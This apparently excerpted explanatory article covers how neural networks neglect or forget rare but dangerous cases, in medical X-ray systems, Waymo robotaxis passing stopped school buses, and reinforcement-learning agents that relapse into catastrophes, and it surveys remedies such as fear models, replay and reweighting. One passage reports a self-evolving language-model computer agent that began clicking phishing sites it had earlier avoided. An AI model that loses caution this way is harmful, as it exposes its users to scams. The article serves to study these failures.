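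In medical imaging, networks do not always perform worst on the rarest cases. In a set of limb X-rays, metal hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal images and degenerative joint disease in 43%, yet the network had an AUC of 0.98 for the hardware and only 0.76 for the joint disease. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and the original labels marked it as abnormal only 60% of the time. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of them overall but 91.1% of the cervical ones, which made up 13% of the total. It detected 95.7% of an even rarer type, although that figure is uncertain because it comes from only 29 images.

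Engineers can look for such groups without knowing in advance what they are. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal activity. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and in 17% of those in a cluster with many errors. The same method barely separated the groups of limb X-rays.

In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) scored each image by whether the hidden units it activated were also active for many training images of the predicted class. A network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 0.87% of all test images but 11.2% of the 356 with unusually low scores. Volunteers who compared low- and high-scoring fours noticed that the low-scoring ones often had a closed, triangular top, a shape found in only 6% of the fours in the training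 data.

### Rare diseases in newer systems

Newer systems still have trouble with rare conditions. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition that used more than 145,000 chest X-rays from two collections, with radiologists labelling the images for development and testing. Every team's system did substantially worse on rare diseases, found in fewer than 1% of images, than on common ones. This looks like neglect, though rare diseases may also be harder to recognize on an X-ray. A separate task tested the systems on six rare diseases that were missing from the training data, so failures on that task could be due to the lack of examples.

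Some measures make a system look worse at detecting rare diseases than it is. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2026) describes RayDINO, which had an AUPRC of 0.570 on common findings and 0.227 on rare ones. AUPRC reflects both how many cases a system finds and how many of its alarms are correct. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of images with the finding, which is above 10% for the common findings and below 1% for the rare ones. RayDINO therefore scored less than 6 times the chance level on common findings and more than 22 times the chance level on rare ones. Its lower AUPRC on rare findings is not evidence that it learned them less well.

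Detection also still depends on how visible a finding is. A commercial system tested in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system for selected CT-anchored thoracic findings* (2026) did best on conspicuous findings, particularly pneumothorax and fractures, and worse on subtle or diffuse ones. Its good overall result for pneumothorax does not show how well it detects cases without a chest drain.

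*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) describes how the developers of another system added training X-rays of patients lying on their backs, with the findings marked by hand. This helped to reduce a known tendency to mistake drains for pneumothorax, which suggests that the earlier training data were part of the cause of these false alarms.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

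When a US school bus stops with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, children may be about to cross the road. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past such buses. The regulator, NHTSA, began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around one. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by November 17. On December 10 it filed a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

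The update may not have solved the problem. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) stresses that opening an inquiry is not a finding of fault, and points out that the total number of incidents is not public. Without that total and the distance driven before and after the update, it is impossible to tell whether the cars got better or worse.

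School officials counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a car can break the rule without getting a citation.

The cause of the later incidents has not been officially established, and finding it is one purpose of the inquiry. The recall attributed the original problem to software. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car pass a bus after slowing down or stopping. The fault could lie in a trained network, in a programmed rule about when to start moving again, or in how the two work together. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has reported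 that a network forgot school buses, neglected them or lacked examples of them.

Correct behaviour is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that tells drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the car still stops and the error goes unnoticed.

A fleet's crash rate could also have been excellent while its cars were passing stopped school buses. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*.

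Even if a car hit a child while illegally passing a school bus, the effect on a fleet's overall crash rate could be hard to detect. As an invented example, suppose a fleet has two crashes per million miles, and in that distance meets 100 stopped school buses and illegally passes 10 of them. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hits a child, that adds 0.01 crashes per million miles and raises the overall rate by only 0.5%. Regulators therefore have to count failures around school buses separately.

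### Proving the cause

An incident report describes the behavior of one system with one training history. It can show that a car passed a stopped school bus, and sometimes which part of the software caused the error, but not what the car would have done if its training data had contained more stopped school buses or if it had trained on them later.

The cyclone experiment allows that comparison because Sun and colleagues knew exactly what each network had trained on, changed only the data, and repeated the training from five sets of random weights. The networks trained on randomly reduced data still forecast the strongest storms, so the others must have failed because their data lacked cyclones.

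The same design could separate neglect from forgetting. Researchers could study neglect by putting the strong cyclones back a few at a time, spread evenly through training, and measuring how many a network needs to forecast them. They could study forgetting by training the network on all the cyclones first, then testing saved copies as training continues on ordinary weather. Carmakers could run similar tests with scenes of stopped school buses.

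Removing data proves that absence can cause a failure, not that it caused a particular failure on the road.

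## Agents that forget the dangers they have learned to avoid

The cars, X-ray systems and weather models described so far learned from data that people had collected. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent produces much of its own data by acting, so what it has learned affects what it learns from next. An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting examples of it. If training continues, the danger makes up less and less of the data, and the agent's network may forget to avoid it until another catastrophe provides new examples.

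### Learning from experience

At each step, an agent observes the current situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The goal of training is to find a policy that earns a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting less.

Many agents rely on a Q-function. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target

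y = r + β × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where β, the discount factor, is at most 1. If a crash has a reward of −100 and ends the episode, the target is simply −100.

In a small problem, the Q-function can be a table. The entry for "drive on when a child is ahead" then changes only when the agent does exactly that, so the agent keeps what it learned from a bad experience. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. All the values then depend on shared weights, so the overlap that French blamed for forgetting can affect them too.

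A DQN usually keeps its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. Other agents adjust the policy directly, and many of these train only on their latest steps and then discard them.

### How a danger drops out of the data

Suppose an agent has ten catastrophes in its first 100,000 steps and then learns to avoid them. Its replay buffer keeps the latest million steps and it trains on batches of 32, the settings used for one agent in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). After a million steps, about one batch in 3,100 contains a catastrophe. By 1.1 million steps, all ten have left the buffer, and only their effect on the weights remains.

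An unlimited buffer keeps the ten catastrophes but dilutes them. After ten million steps they make up one in a million of the stored steps, so a batch of 32 contains one about every 31,000 updates. If the agent makes one update per step, the number of exposures to a catastrophe between steps t₁ and t₂ is about

10 × 32 × ln(t₂/t₁)

This gives about 740 exposures between steps one million and ten million, and about 740 more between steps ten million and 100 million. In the shuffled driving data, by contrast, child scenes always made up one in 10,000. A larger penalty increases the effect of each exposure but not how often exposures occur.

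An agent that avoids a catastrophe may still collect data on the dangerous situation. An agent can stay away from a cliff, but a car cannot stop children from stepping into the road. If the car always brakes for them, its replay buffer will contain scenes in which it brakes for a child, but none in which it drives on. If training on other scenes then gradually raises the estimated value of driving on when a child is in the road, the buffer has no example to correct the error.

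### The player on the hill

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) named this problem after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill for ever because it always rolled back down. The paper demonstrated the problem with a very simple game, Adventure Seeker.

A player stands on a hill that rises to the right. The state is the player's position s, between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The player moves left (a = −1) or right (a = +1):

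new s = s + 0.01 × a + noise

The noise is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is often as large as the move. The reward at each step is s, so higher positions give more reward. A player who goes below 0 or above 1 falls off, and the episode ends.

A good policy is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. At 0.98, a player has a 16% chance of falling when moving right and about a 0.1% chance when moving left. A player who starts in the middle and always moves right falls after about 50 steps, with a total reward of about 38. A player who stays around 0.9 earns that much every 42 steps and can keep going.

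A DQN with 128 hidden units soon learned to avoid falling. With further training, its policy collapsed into always moving right, and it kept falling periodically. Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward, since being higher is better everywhere on the slope and only the falls contradict this. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate also leveled off above zero.

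These experiments show that the agent relapses, but they are weaker evidence of why, because Lipton and colleagues did not test whether changing the share of falls in the data affected the relapses.

### A separate network for fear

Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within k steps of state s. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each. It never discards a danger state, which is affordable because catastrophes are few. With k = 5, the ten catastrophes in the example above would supply about 50 danger states, and every batch of 32 would contain 16 of them. (French's two-network model also kept old learning apart from new.)

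The agent's learning target then becomes

y = r + β × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the reward for a step was at most 1, so moving to a state with a fear of 0.5 cost 20. The penalty grew from zero to full strength over the first 1,000 steps.

Penalizing fear could make an agent too timid to do its job, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy under the original reward spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. Then the best policy under the altered reward satisfies

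loss in average reward per step ≤ λ × ε

In the proof, fear penalties lower the original best policy's score by at most λ × ε. The best policy under the altered reward scores at least as well as the original one when both are penalized, and removing the penalties cannot lower its score.

When ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 with λ = 0.5 but could be 0.4 with λ = 40, which is a lot when the highest reward is 1. To keep the loss below 0.01 at this λ, the best policy would have to spend less than 0.025% of its time in danger. The theorem also assumes an accurate fear model, though a second theorem allows for errors that shrink as the model gets more examples. Neither theorem guarantees that a DQN will find the best policy or keep it.

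In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. In Cart-Pole, however, some agents kept failing with k = 5 because the warning came too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues raised k to 20.

The results on Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, were mixed. In Asteroids, the fear model led to more reward and fewer lost lives. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN earned nothing in the time allowed, while the agent with the fear model learned quickly. This shows a benefit for initial learning rather than for remembering. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the reward, but the agent lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have traded lives for points, and a fear factor of only 0.5 may have made the trade worthwhile.

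Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training an ordinary DQN more often on the catastrophic states. It did no better than the plain DQN, which is surprising if dilution is the whole problem. Perhaps the agent learns too little from the catastrophic states alone about the moments before them, when it can still escape. But they give no figures for this test, and other sampling rules, such as prioritized replay, might do better.

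The fear model has to see some catastrophes before it can prevent any, and someone has to define what counts as one.

### The lapses in Pong

Saunders and colleagues looked more closely at why an agent goes back to a danger it has learned to avoid. In the video game Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle entered a zone near the bottom of the screen. The penalty for a catastrophe exceeded the best possible score in a game by 46 points, so entering the zone was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but the rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero.

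There were two likely explanations. The agent chose its actions at random according to their probabilities, so it might have picked the bad one by chance. Or training might have kept damaging what it had learned. To separate the two, the team studied an agent that received the penalty while another program blocked the move itself, and counted its attempts. They made the agent always choose its most probable action, set the learning rate to zero, or did both:

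| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempts per 1,000 games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, by probability | 0.0001 | 12 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 79 |
| Random, by probability | 0 | 3 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, removing the randomness from its choices raised the rate of catastrophes, perhaps because an agent without randomness repeats a bad move whenever it ranks that move first. Stopping the learning but keeping the randomness cut the rate by three quarters, and removing both brought it to zero. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

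This is good evidence of forgetting, since the same network gave the right response at one moment and a dangerous one later. It also suggests freezing the weights before using the agent, as a simple precaution. But a frozen agent can't learn anything new, and engineers have to check that they didn't freeze it when the probability was 0.3.

It is less certain that a lack of examples caused the lapses. The agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames and had no replay buffer, so it must have gone through many updates without an example of one. But networks can change their answers quickly even when the mixture of data stays the same. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update changed a DQN's preferred action in roughly 10% of states across a range of Atari games. Late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped improving,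 the figure was still about 5%. Most of the more than 50 practitioners they surveyed had expected far slower change; the median guess was 1,000 updates for a 10% change.

The churn continued when Schaul and colleagues kept the data distribution fixed, so examples disappearing from the data can't be its main cause. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes churn as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states that were not in the latest batch, which is again interference through shared weights. Churn may therefore produce the error, and dilution may determine how long it lasts before an example corrects it.

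Schaul and colleagues found less churn when the best action was clearly better than the next best, so churn probably affects choices involving danger less than trivial ones. They also studied a different kind of agent from the one in Pong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping dangerous examples at a fixed share of the data and checking whether the swings continue.

Recurring crashes can have causes other than forgetting. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. They suspected forgetting, so they restarted some episodes from situations that had previously ended badly. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not rise. Some of the crashes were probably unavoidable, because another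 vehicle moved at random and the car's position readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, had random errors of about 0.1. Crashes could also have become less frequent without raising the average reward if the more cautious car reached its target less often.

### Do larger agents forget too?

The agents in these experiments were small and started from random weights. Nobody appears to have repeated the Pong diagnosis on a large pretrained agent, but work from 2025 and 2026 tests parts of the problem.

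The most reassuring results come from robotics. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large pretrained models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, without rehearsal, and their success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points. The method also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

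The large pretrained model, LoRA and reinforcement learning all helped to limit forgetting. On one set of tasks, forgetting rose from 0.3 points to 40.9 when Hu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and to 78.7 when they used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. When they replaced the large model with a network of 12 million parameters, average success dropped by 53.7 points over the course of training. The small agents of 2016 to 2018 lacked the large pretrained model and LoRA, so their forgetting may well overstate the problem for newer systems. However, Hu and colleagues only tested whether robots could still do whole tasks, so their results don't show whether the robots still avoided a rare danger.

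Supervised robot models forget much more when they are not retrained on old examples. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports losses of about 70 and 75 points for two large models trained on a series of tasks without this rehearsal. Storing 20% of the old data almost eliminated forgetting, and storing 2% limited it to roughly 10 to 20 points. With ten stored samples per task, forgetting was nearly complete. An agent that has seen only ten catastrophes may likewise forget how to avoid them.

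In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether an agent would remember a safety rule. A simulated robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, without tipping over a coffee mug that stood in the way. The rule about the mug never changed, but an agent trained with a standard method for obeying safety limits broke it much more often just after switching from the tap to the button. This happened again on the second switch to the button, so unfamiliarity with the task can't be the whole explanation.

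A version with elastic weight consolidation and a penalty for tipping the mug avoided these spikes, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for the other agent. This is weak evidence that it remembered the rule, because an arm that rarely reaches for its goal may rarely come near the mug. In small simulated environments, *SafeAdapt* (2026) found that elastic weight consolidation could also fail to preserve safe behaviour. The paper's own method keeps the weights within a region where the agent provably stays safe, but it needs a complete list of the safety-critical states.

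In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter language-model agent that operates a computer and had trained on tasks generated from its own recent failures. After this training, the agent clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before. The case resembles the player on the hill because training that concentrates on failures gives little practice in situations the agent already handles well. But Shao and colleagues did not test whether the caution was gone from the weights or only hidden. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved reasoning without weakening safety, so self-improvement does not always have this effect.

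In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that caution can survive later training. He first trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to use simulated tools safely, for example by asking for a missing drug dose instead of guessing it. When he then trained them to be more helpful, they kept an average of 84% of the gain in safety. When he trained for helpfulness first and safety second, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived.

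Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. He also used a fixed collection of better and worse attempts, so the models' growing caution did not change their training data the way it does for an agent that keeps learning from its own actions.

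## Making rare cases count for more

If a network gets too little practice on a rare case, engineers can draw the rare examples more often (oversampling) or multiply their loss by a larger number (reweighting). Either method on its own changes the goal of training, because the rare examples then count for more. If engineers oversample but scale down the loss on the rare examples to offset the extra draws, the goal stays the same and progress towards it can be less noisy.

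### Four ways to train on one case in 10,000

The correction multiplies the loss on each example by an importance weight, a number separate from the network's own weights:

importance weight = true frequency / sampling frequency

Testers use the same correction to estimate a realistic failure rate from failures in a deliberately dangerous test. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) explains why it works: an example drawn ten times as often counts a tenth as much each time, so its expected contribution stays the same.

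Suppose engineers raise the share of child scenes from 0.01% to 10%. The importance weight of a child scene is then 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and that of an ordinary scene is 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. Consider a network weight that matters only when a child is in the road. Its gradient is g in those scenes and 0 in all others. The last column gives the number of scenes at which the signal equals the noise.

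| Method | Child share of draws | Child loss multiplied by | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | Scenes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 g | 0.01 g | 10,000 |
| Oversampling, corrected | 10% | 0.001 | 0.0001 g | 0.0003 g | 9 |
| Oversampling, uncorrected | 10% | 1 | 0.1 g | 0.3 g | 9 |
| Reweighting alone | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 g | 10 g | 10,000 |

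Reweighting alone does not reduce the noise. A scene with a child still appears only about once in 39 batches, and reweighting makes its gradient 1,000 times as large.

Corrected oversampling helps much less if ordinary scenes also push the weight at random. If these pushes have a standard deviation of 1% of g, the number of scenes needed falls only from 20,000 to about 11,000. If the standard deviation equals g, the number rises from 100 million to 111 million, because the engineers now draw fewer ordinary scenes and multiply each one by 1.11. Without the correction, this second case would need only about 100 scenes, because the signal from the child scenes would be 1,000 times as strong.

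The correction also leaves the child's share of the average loss at one ten-thousandth. If Gu and colleagues are right that a model uses its capacity where that lowers the average loss most, corrected oversampling won't make a rare fact any more worth storing.

Without the correction, a mistake on a child scene counts as much as about 1,100 mistakes on ordinary scenes, which may be what the engineers want. Multiplying each loss by the harm of a mistake turns the average loss into an estimate of expected harm. If failing to brake for a child does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, even a factor of 1,100 is too small.

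### More danger per mile

In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues applied corrected oversampling to road tests of self-driving cars. They trained the simulated drivers around the car to make dangerous moves at well-chosen moments, and weighted each result by how likely those moves are in natural traffic. They trained these drivers only on data from critical moments, the approach supported by Liu and Feng's theorem about rare events. They then tested a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. At that rate, the 300 million accident-free miles needed to rule out a rate of one accident per 100 million miles would shrink to between 3,000 and 300,000.

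The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the engineers know natural traffic. If their traffic model makes a certain dangerous move 100 times too rare, the estimated risk from that move will be 100 times too low. If the model never produces the move, importance weighting can't add its risk to the estimate.

### Replaying what went wrong

Agents that learn from their own actions can oversample without anyone labelling the dangerous cases. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a replay buffer that favours steps with a large error δ, the gap between the learning target and the network's current estimate. Step i has a priority of p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where ε is a small constant, and the agent draws it with probability

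P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

With α = 0, every step is equally likely. The correction multiplies the update from each step by

w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of steps in the buffer. Agents usually divide this by the largest such weight, so that no update grows. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which brings the method to language models, explains that β rises from a small value to 1 during training. The agent therefore begins with a changed goal and ends with the original one.

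Suppose a buffer of a million steps contains ten catastrophes, each with an error of 100, while all other steps have an error of 1. Under uniform sampling, about one in 3,100 batches of 32 steps contains a catastrophe. This rises to about one in 310 with α = 0.5 and about one in 31 with α = 1. If α and β are both 1, each catastrophe is sampled 100 times as often as an ordinary step, but each sample of it is weighted a hundredth as much.

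Prioritized replay may not help an agent that has learned to avoid a danger and then begins to forget. New steps get the highest priority, so the agent replays each of them at least once, and the buffer stores the error from the most recent replay. Once the agent has learned from a catastrophe, that error is small. It stays small in the buffer until the agent draws the step again, even if the network's estimate for that step has since become wrong. The agent can also replay steps with very large errors so often that it rarely replays any others. *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) describes a variant that sets the priority to 1/rank, so that only the order of the errors matters. In the experiments with the fear model, training an ordinary agent more often on catastrophic states did not help.

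### How much old data is enough

Rehearsal, also called replay, normally needs old examples. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed replacing missing examples with pseudopatterns, which are random inputs paired with the network's recorded outputs. French's two-network model later used them too. Pseudopatterns protect old learning less well than real examples do. They would probably protect a driving network's response to a child in the road very poorly, because random pixels almost never resemble a child.

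For language models, a small amount of real data can go a long way. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They found that the loss on pretraining data afterwards was close to

L_before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. Replay therefore has the same effect on forgetting as a larger model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so replaying 1% has the effect of a model 6.4 times as large and divides the middle term by about four. For mathematics problems it divides it by about 28. Bethune and colleagues suggest 1% as a rule of thumb.

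That rule concerns the average loss, and replay includes rare cases only in proportion to their share of the old data. If 1% of the scenes in a new round of driving data come from the old mixture, and one old scene in 10,000 contains a child, replay supplies on average one scene with a child per million training scenes. A round of a million scenes has a 37% chance of replaying none. Engineers should therefore deliberately include scenes with children in the replay if performance on them matters.

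The number of old cases that replay covers matters, as well as the amount of replay. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people. When replay made up 10% of the mixture, the models kept a substantial part of the old facts. They forgot noticeably less when the replay contained one biography of every old person than when it contained two biographies of half of them. Elastic weight consolidation slowed the forgetting in these experiments but did not change how much the models eventually forgot.

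*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with the amount of training fixed, raising the share of replay from 0% to 50% reduced forgetting but also steadily reduced what a model learned from medical text. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay increased learning from new data when they kept the amount of new data fixed and shortened pretraining to make room for replay. With the best share of replay, their 150-million-parameter models learned as much as they would have learned from 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new data without replay. With an 8-billion-parameter model, replay raised accuracy on questions in Basque, which makes up 0.035% of a large collection of web text, by 2%. Replay helped most when pretraining had contained little or none of the new material, so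 it may help a model learn rare material as well as retain what it already knows.

A fixed share spends much of the replay on material the model would have kept anyway. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new examples compete for places in each batch:

score of a new example = current loss − loss of a model specialized in the new material

score of an old example = current loss − loss of the original model

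The highest-scoring half of the candidates make up the batch. When a 12-billion-parameter model trained on legal texts this way, it learned them as well as with 10% fixed replay, and its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. In training on German, the rule led to a replay share of 24% and gave the most protection to the kinds of knowledge that were otherwise forgotten most. For each unit of difference in forgetting between two categories without replay, 0.93 remained with 17% fixed replay, 0.78 with 32%, and 0.39 with this rule.

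The rule can only protect examples in the pool of old examples, and it can only score a rare one when that example is drawn as a candidate. With 256 random old candidates per step, a child scene would be among them in about 2.5% of steps. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) studies the wait between appearances in image classification, where a class can return often on average and still be absent for long stretches. Changing how rehearsal revisits classes helped rare ones in some networks trained from scratch, but could lower their accuracy in a pretrained network.

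### Do self-generated examples leave out rare cases?

Most companies don't publish their pretraining data, so people who fine-tune their models can't replay it. But a language model can generate text that resembles its training data. When Marek and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 assistant only the marker for the start of a text, it produced pieces of what looked like medical abstracts, web articles and computer code. They then trained it on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalizing changes in its predictions on the generated text. This almost completely prevented forgetting, measured by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

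Wang and colleagues had much weaker results with self-generated replay. After pretraining, a 160-million-parameter model began its answer correctly for about 95% of the facts. When half of the later training data was text the model had generated from a fixed prompt, accuracy on the old facts fell to 21%. Prompting the model with informative snippets of the new data raised this to 56%, and freezing some layers as well raised it to 59%. The methods differed in several ways, but the difference in tests may matter most. Recalling a particular invented person's employer is a much narrower skill than answering general knowledge questions, and a sample of the model's text can easily omit that person.

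Self-generated replay probably underrepresents rare material, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Even perfect sampling reproduces a topic only as often as the model's probabilities imply. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses 300 generated sequences per task. If one sequence in 10,000 deals with a particular danger, a set of that size has a 3% chance of including it.

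Common sampling settings can make the problem worse. The same paper uses top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%. If a model gives a common drug a probability of 92% and a rare antidote 3%, this rule never picks the antidote. The paper also uses a temperature of 1.5, which makes improbable tokens more likely, so the net effect on rare material is unclear.

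Always following the most probable path can also distort how often a network replays rare events. *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026) studies a model of biological memory that replays sequences of events. Without noise, the model sometimes replayed too many rare events. At other times it got stuck among common events and never reached the rare ones, even though its connections had stored them.

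The penalty used by Marek and colleagues avoids part of the problem because it compares the model's whole list of probabilities at every position, not just the token it picked. A rare antidote then gets some protection wherever the model gave it some probability. But a penalty can't protect the answer to a question that never comes up in the generated text. Writing the prompts by hand would be safer for known dangers.

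### The worst group and the worst cases

Another approach is to replace the average loss with a goal that ignores how common each kind of case is. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups beforehand and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over w: max over groups g of L_g(w)

In the earlier choice between two models, Model A has a worst-group error rate of 1%. Model B fails in every rare critical case, so its worst-group error rate is 100%. The safer Model A is therefore much better under this goal.

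Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, needs no groups. It is the average loss over the worst share c of all cases:

CVaR_c = min over t of { t + (1/c) × average of max(loss − t, 0) }

At the best value of t, about a fraction c of the cases have a loss above t. But this measure can favour the wrong model if the loss ignores harm. Suppose Model A is wrong in about 1% of all cases and Model B in 0.51%. Over the worst 1% of cases, Model A is then wrong almost every time and Model B only 51% of the time. If the loss includes harm, and an error in a rare critical case counts 100,000 times as much, the average loss over the worst 1% is 1 for Model A and about 1,000 for Model B.

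A group with many ambiguous or mislabelled examples can also keep the highest loss throughout training, so group DRO keeps concentrating on it. A large network may also reduce the training loss of every group to almost zero, leaving no group with a clearly higher loss for group DRO to concentrate on. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report that group DRO failed for this reason until they added a strong penalty on large network weights or stopped training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

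### Problems that drop out of self-training

Language models that train on their own solutions can neglect hard problems, even when every problem is equally common in the original data. In self-taught reasoning, a model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems and then trains only on the attempts that reached the right answer, so it trains less often on problems it usually fails. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that over ten rounds of training on science questions, a model trained on hard problems once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. Of the quarter of problems with the fewest exposures, 72.4% were still in the bottom quarter three rounds later, on average across six sets of problems.

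Their method, AdaSTaR, turns first to the problems the model has gone longest without trying, and among those to the ones with the lowest success rate. This alone made the exposures more even, but average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 68.3%. One cause may be that a model that does manage a hard problem more often gets there by faulty reasoning, and then trains on the faulty reasoning. When Koh and colleagues also kept more easy problems in the mixture while the model was weak, average accuracy rose to 77.8%. (Nearly all of the drop came from a single set of problems about cause and effect, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. On the other five sets the average fell by less than one point.)

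The full method matched or beat ten others on all six sets, and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate of them. Hard problems differ from rare ones, but extra training on either can make a model worse if the added examples are bad.

### Extra weight that wears off

Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights can lose their effect during long training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the favoured class much more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions for most of the ratios they tried. They got similar results with a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

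The reason is easiest to see in a network that already classifies every training example correctly. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores further apart, and the push from an example with a margin of m is roughly proportional to

importance weight × e^(−m)

An extra margin of ln 256, or about 5.5, balances a factor of 256. This moves the boundary between cats and dogs a long way when typical margins are around 10, but hardly matters once they reach 500.

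A penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect, because it stops the margins from growing. Batch normalization, which rescales activity inside the network, also restored some, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found this remedy unsatisfying because the effect of an importance weight then depends on an unrelated setting. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained theoretically why the effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), importance weights can still improve a network's performance on new data when training lasts a finite time.

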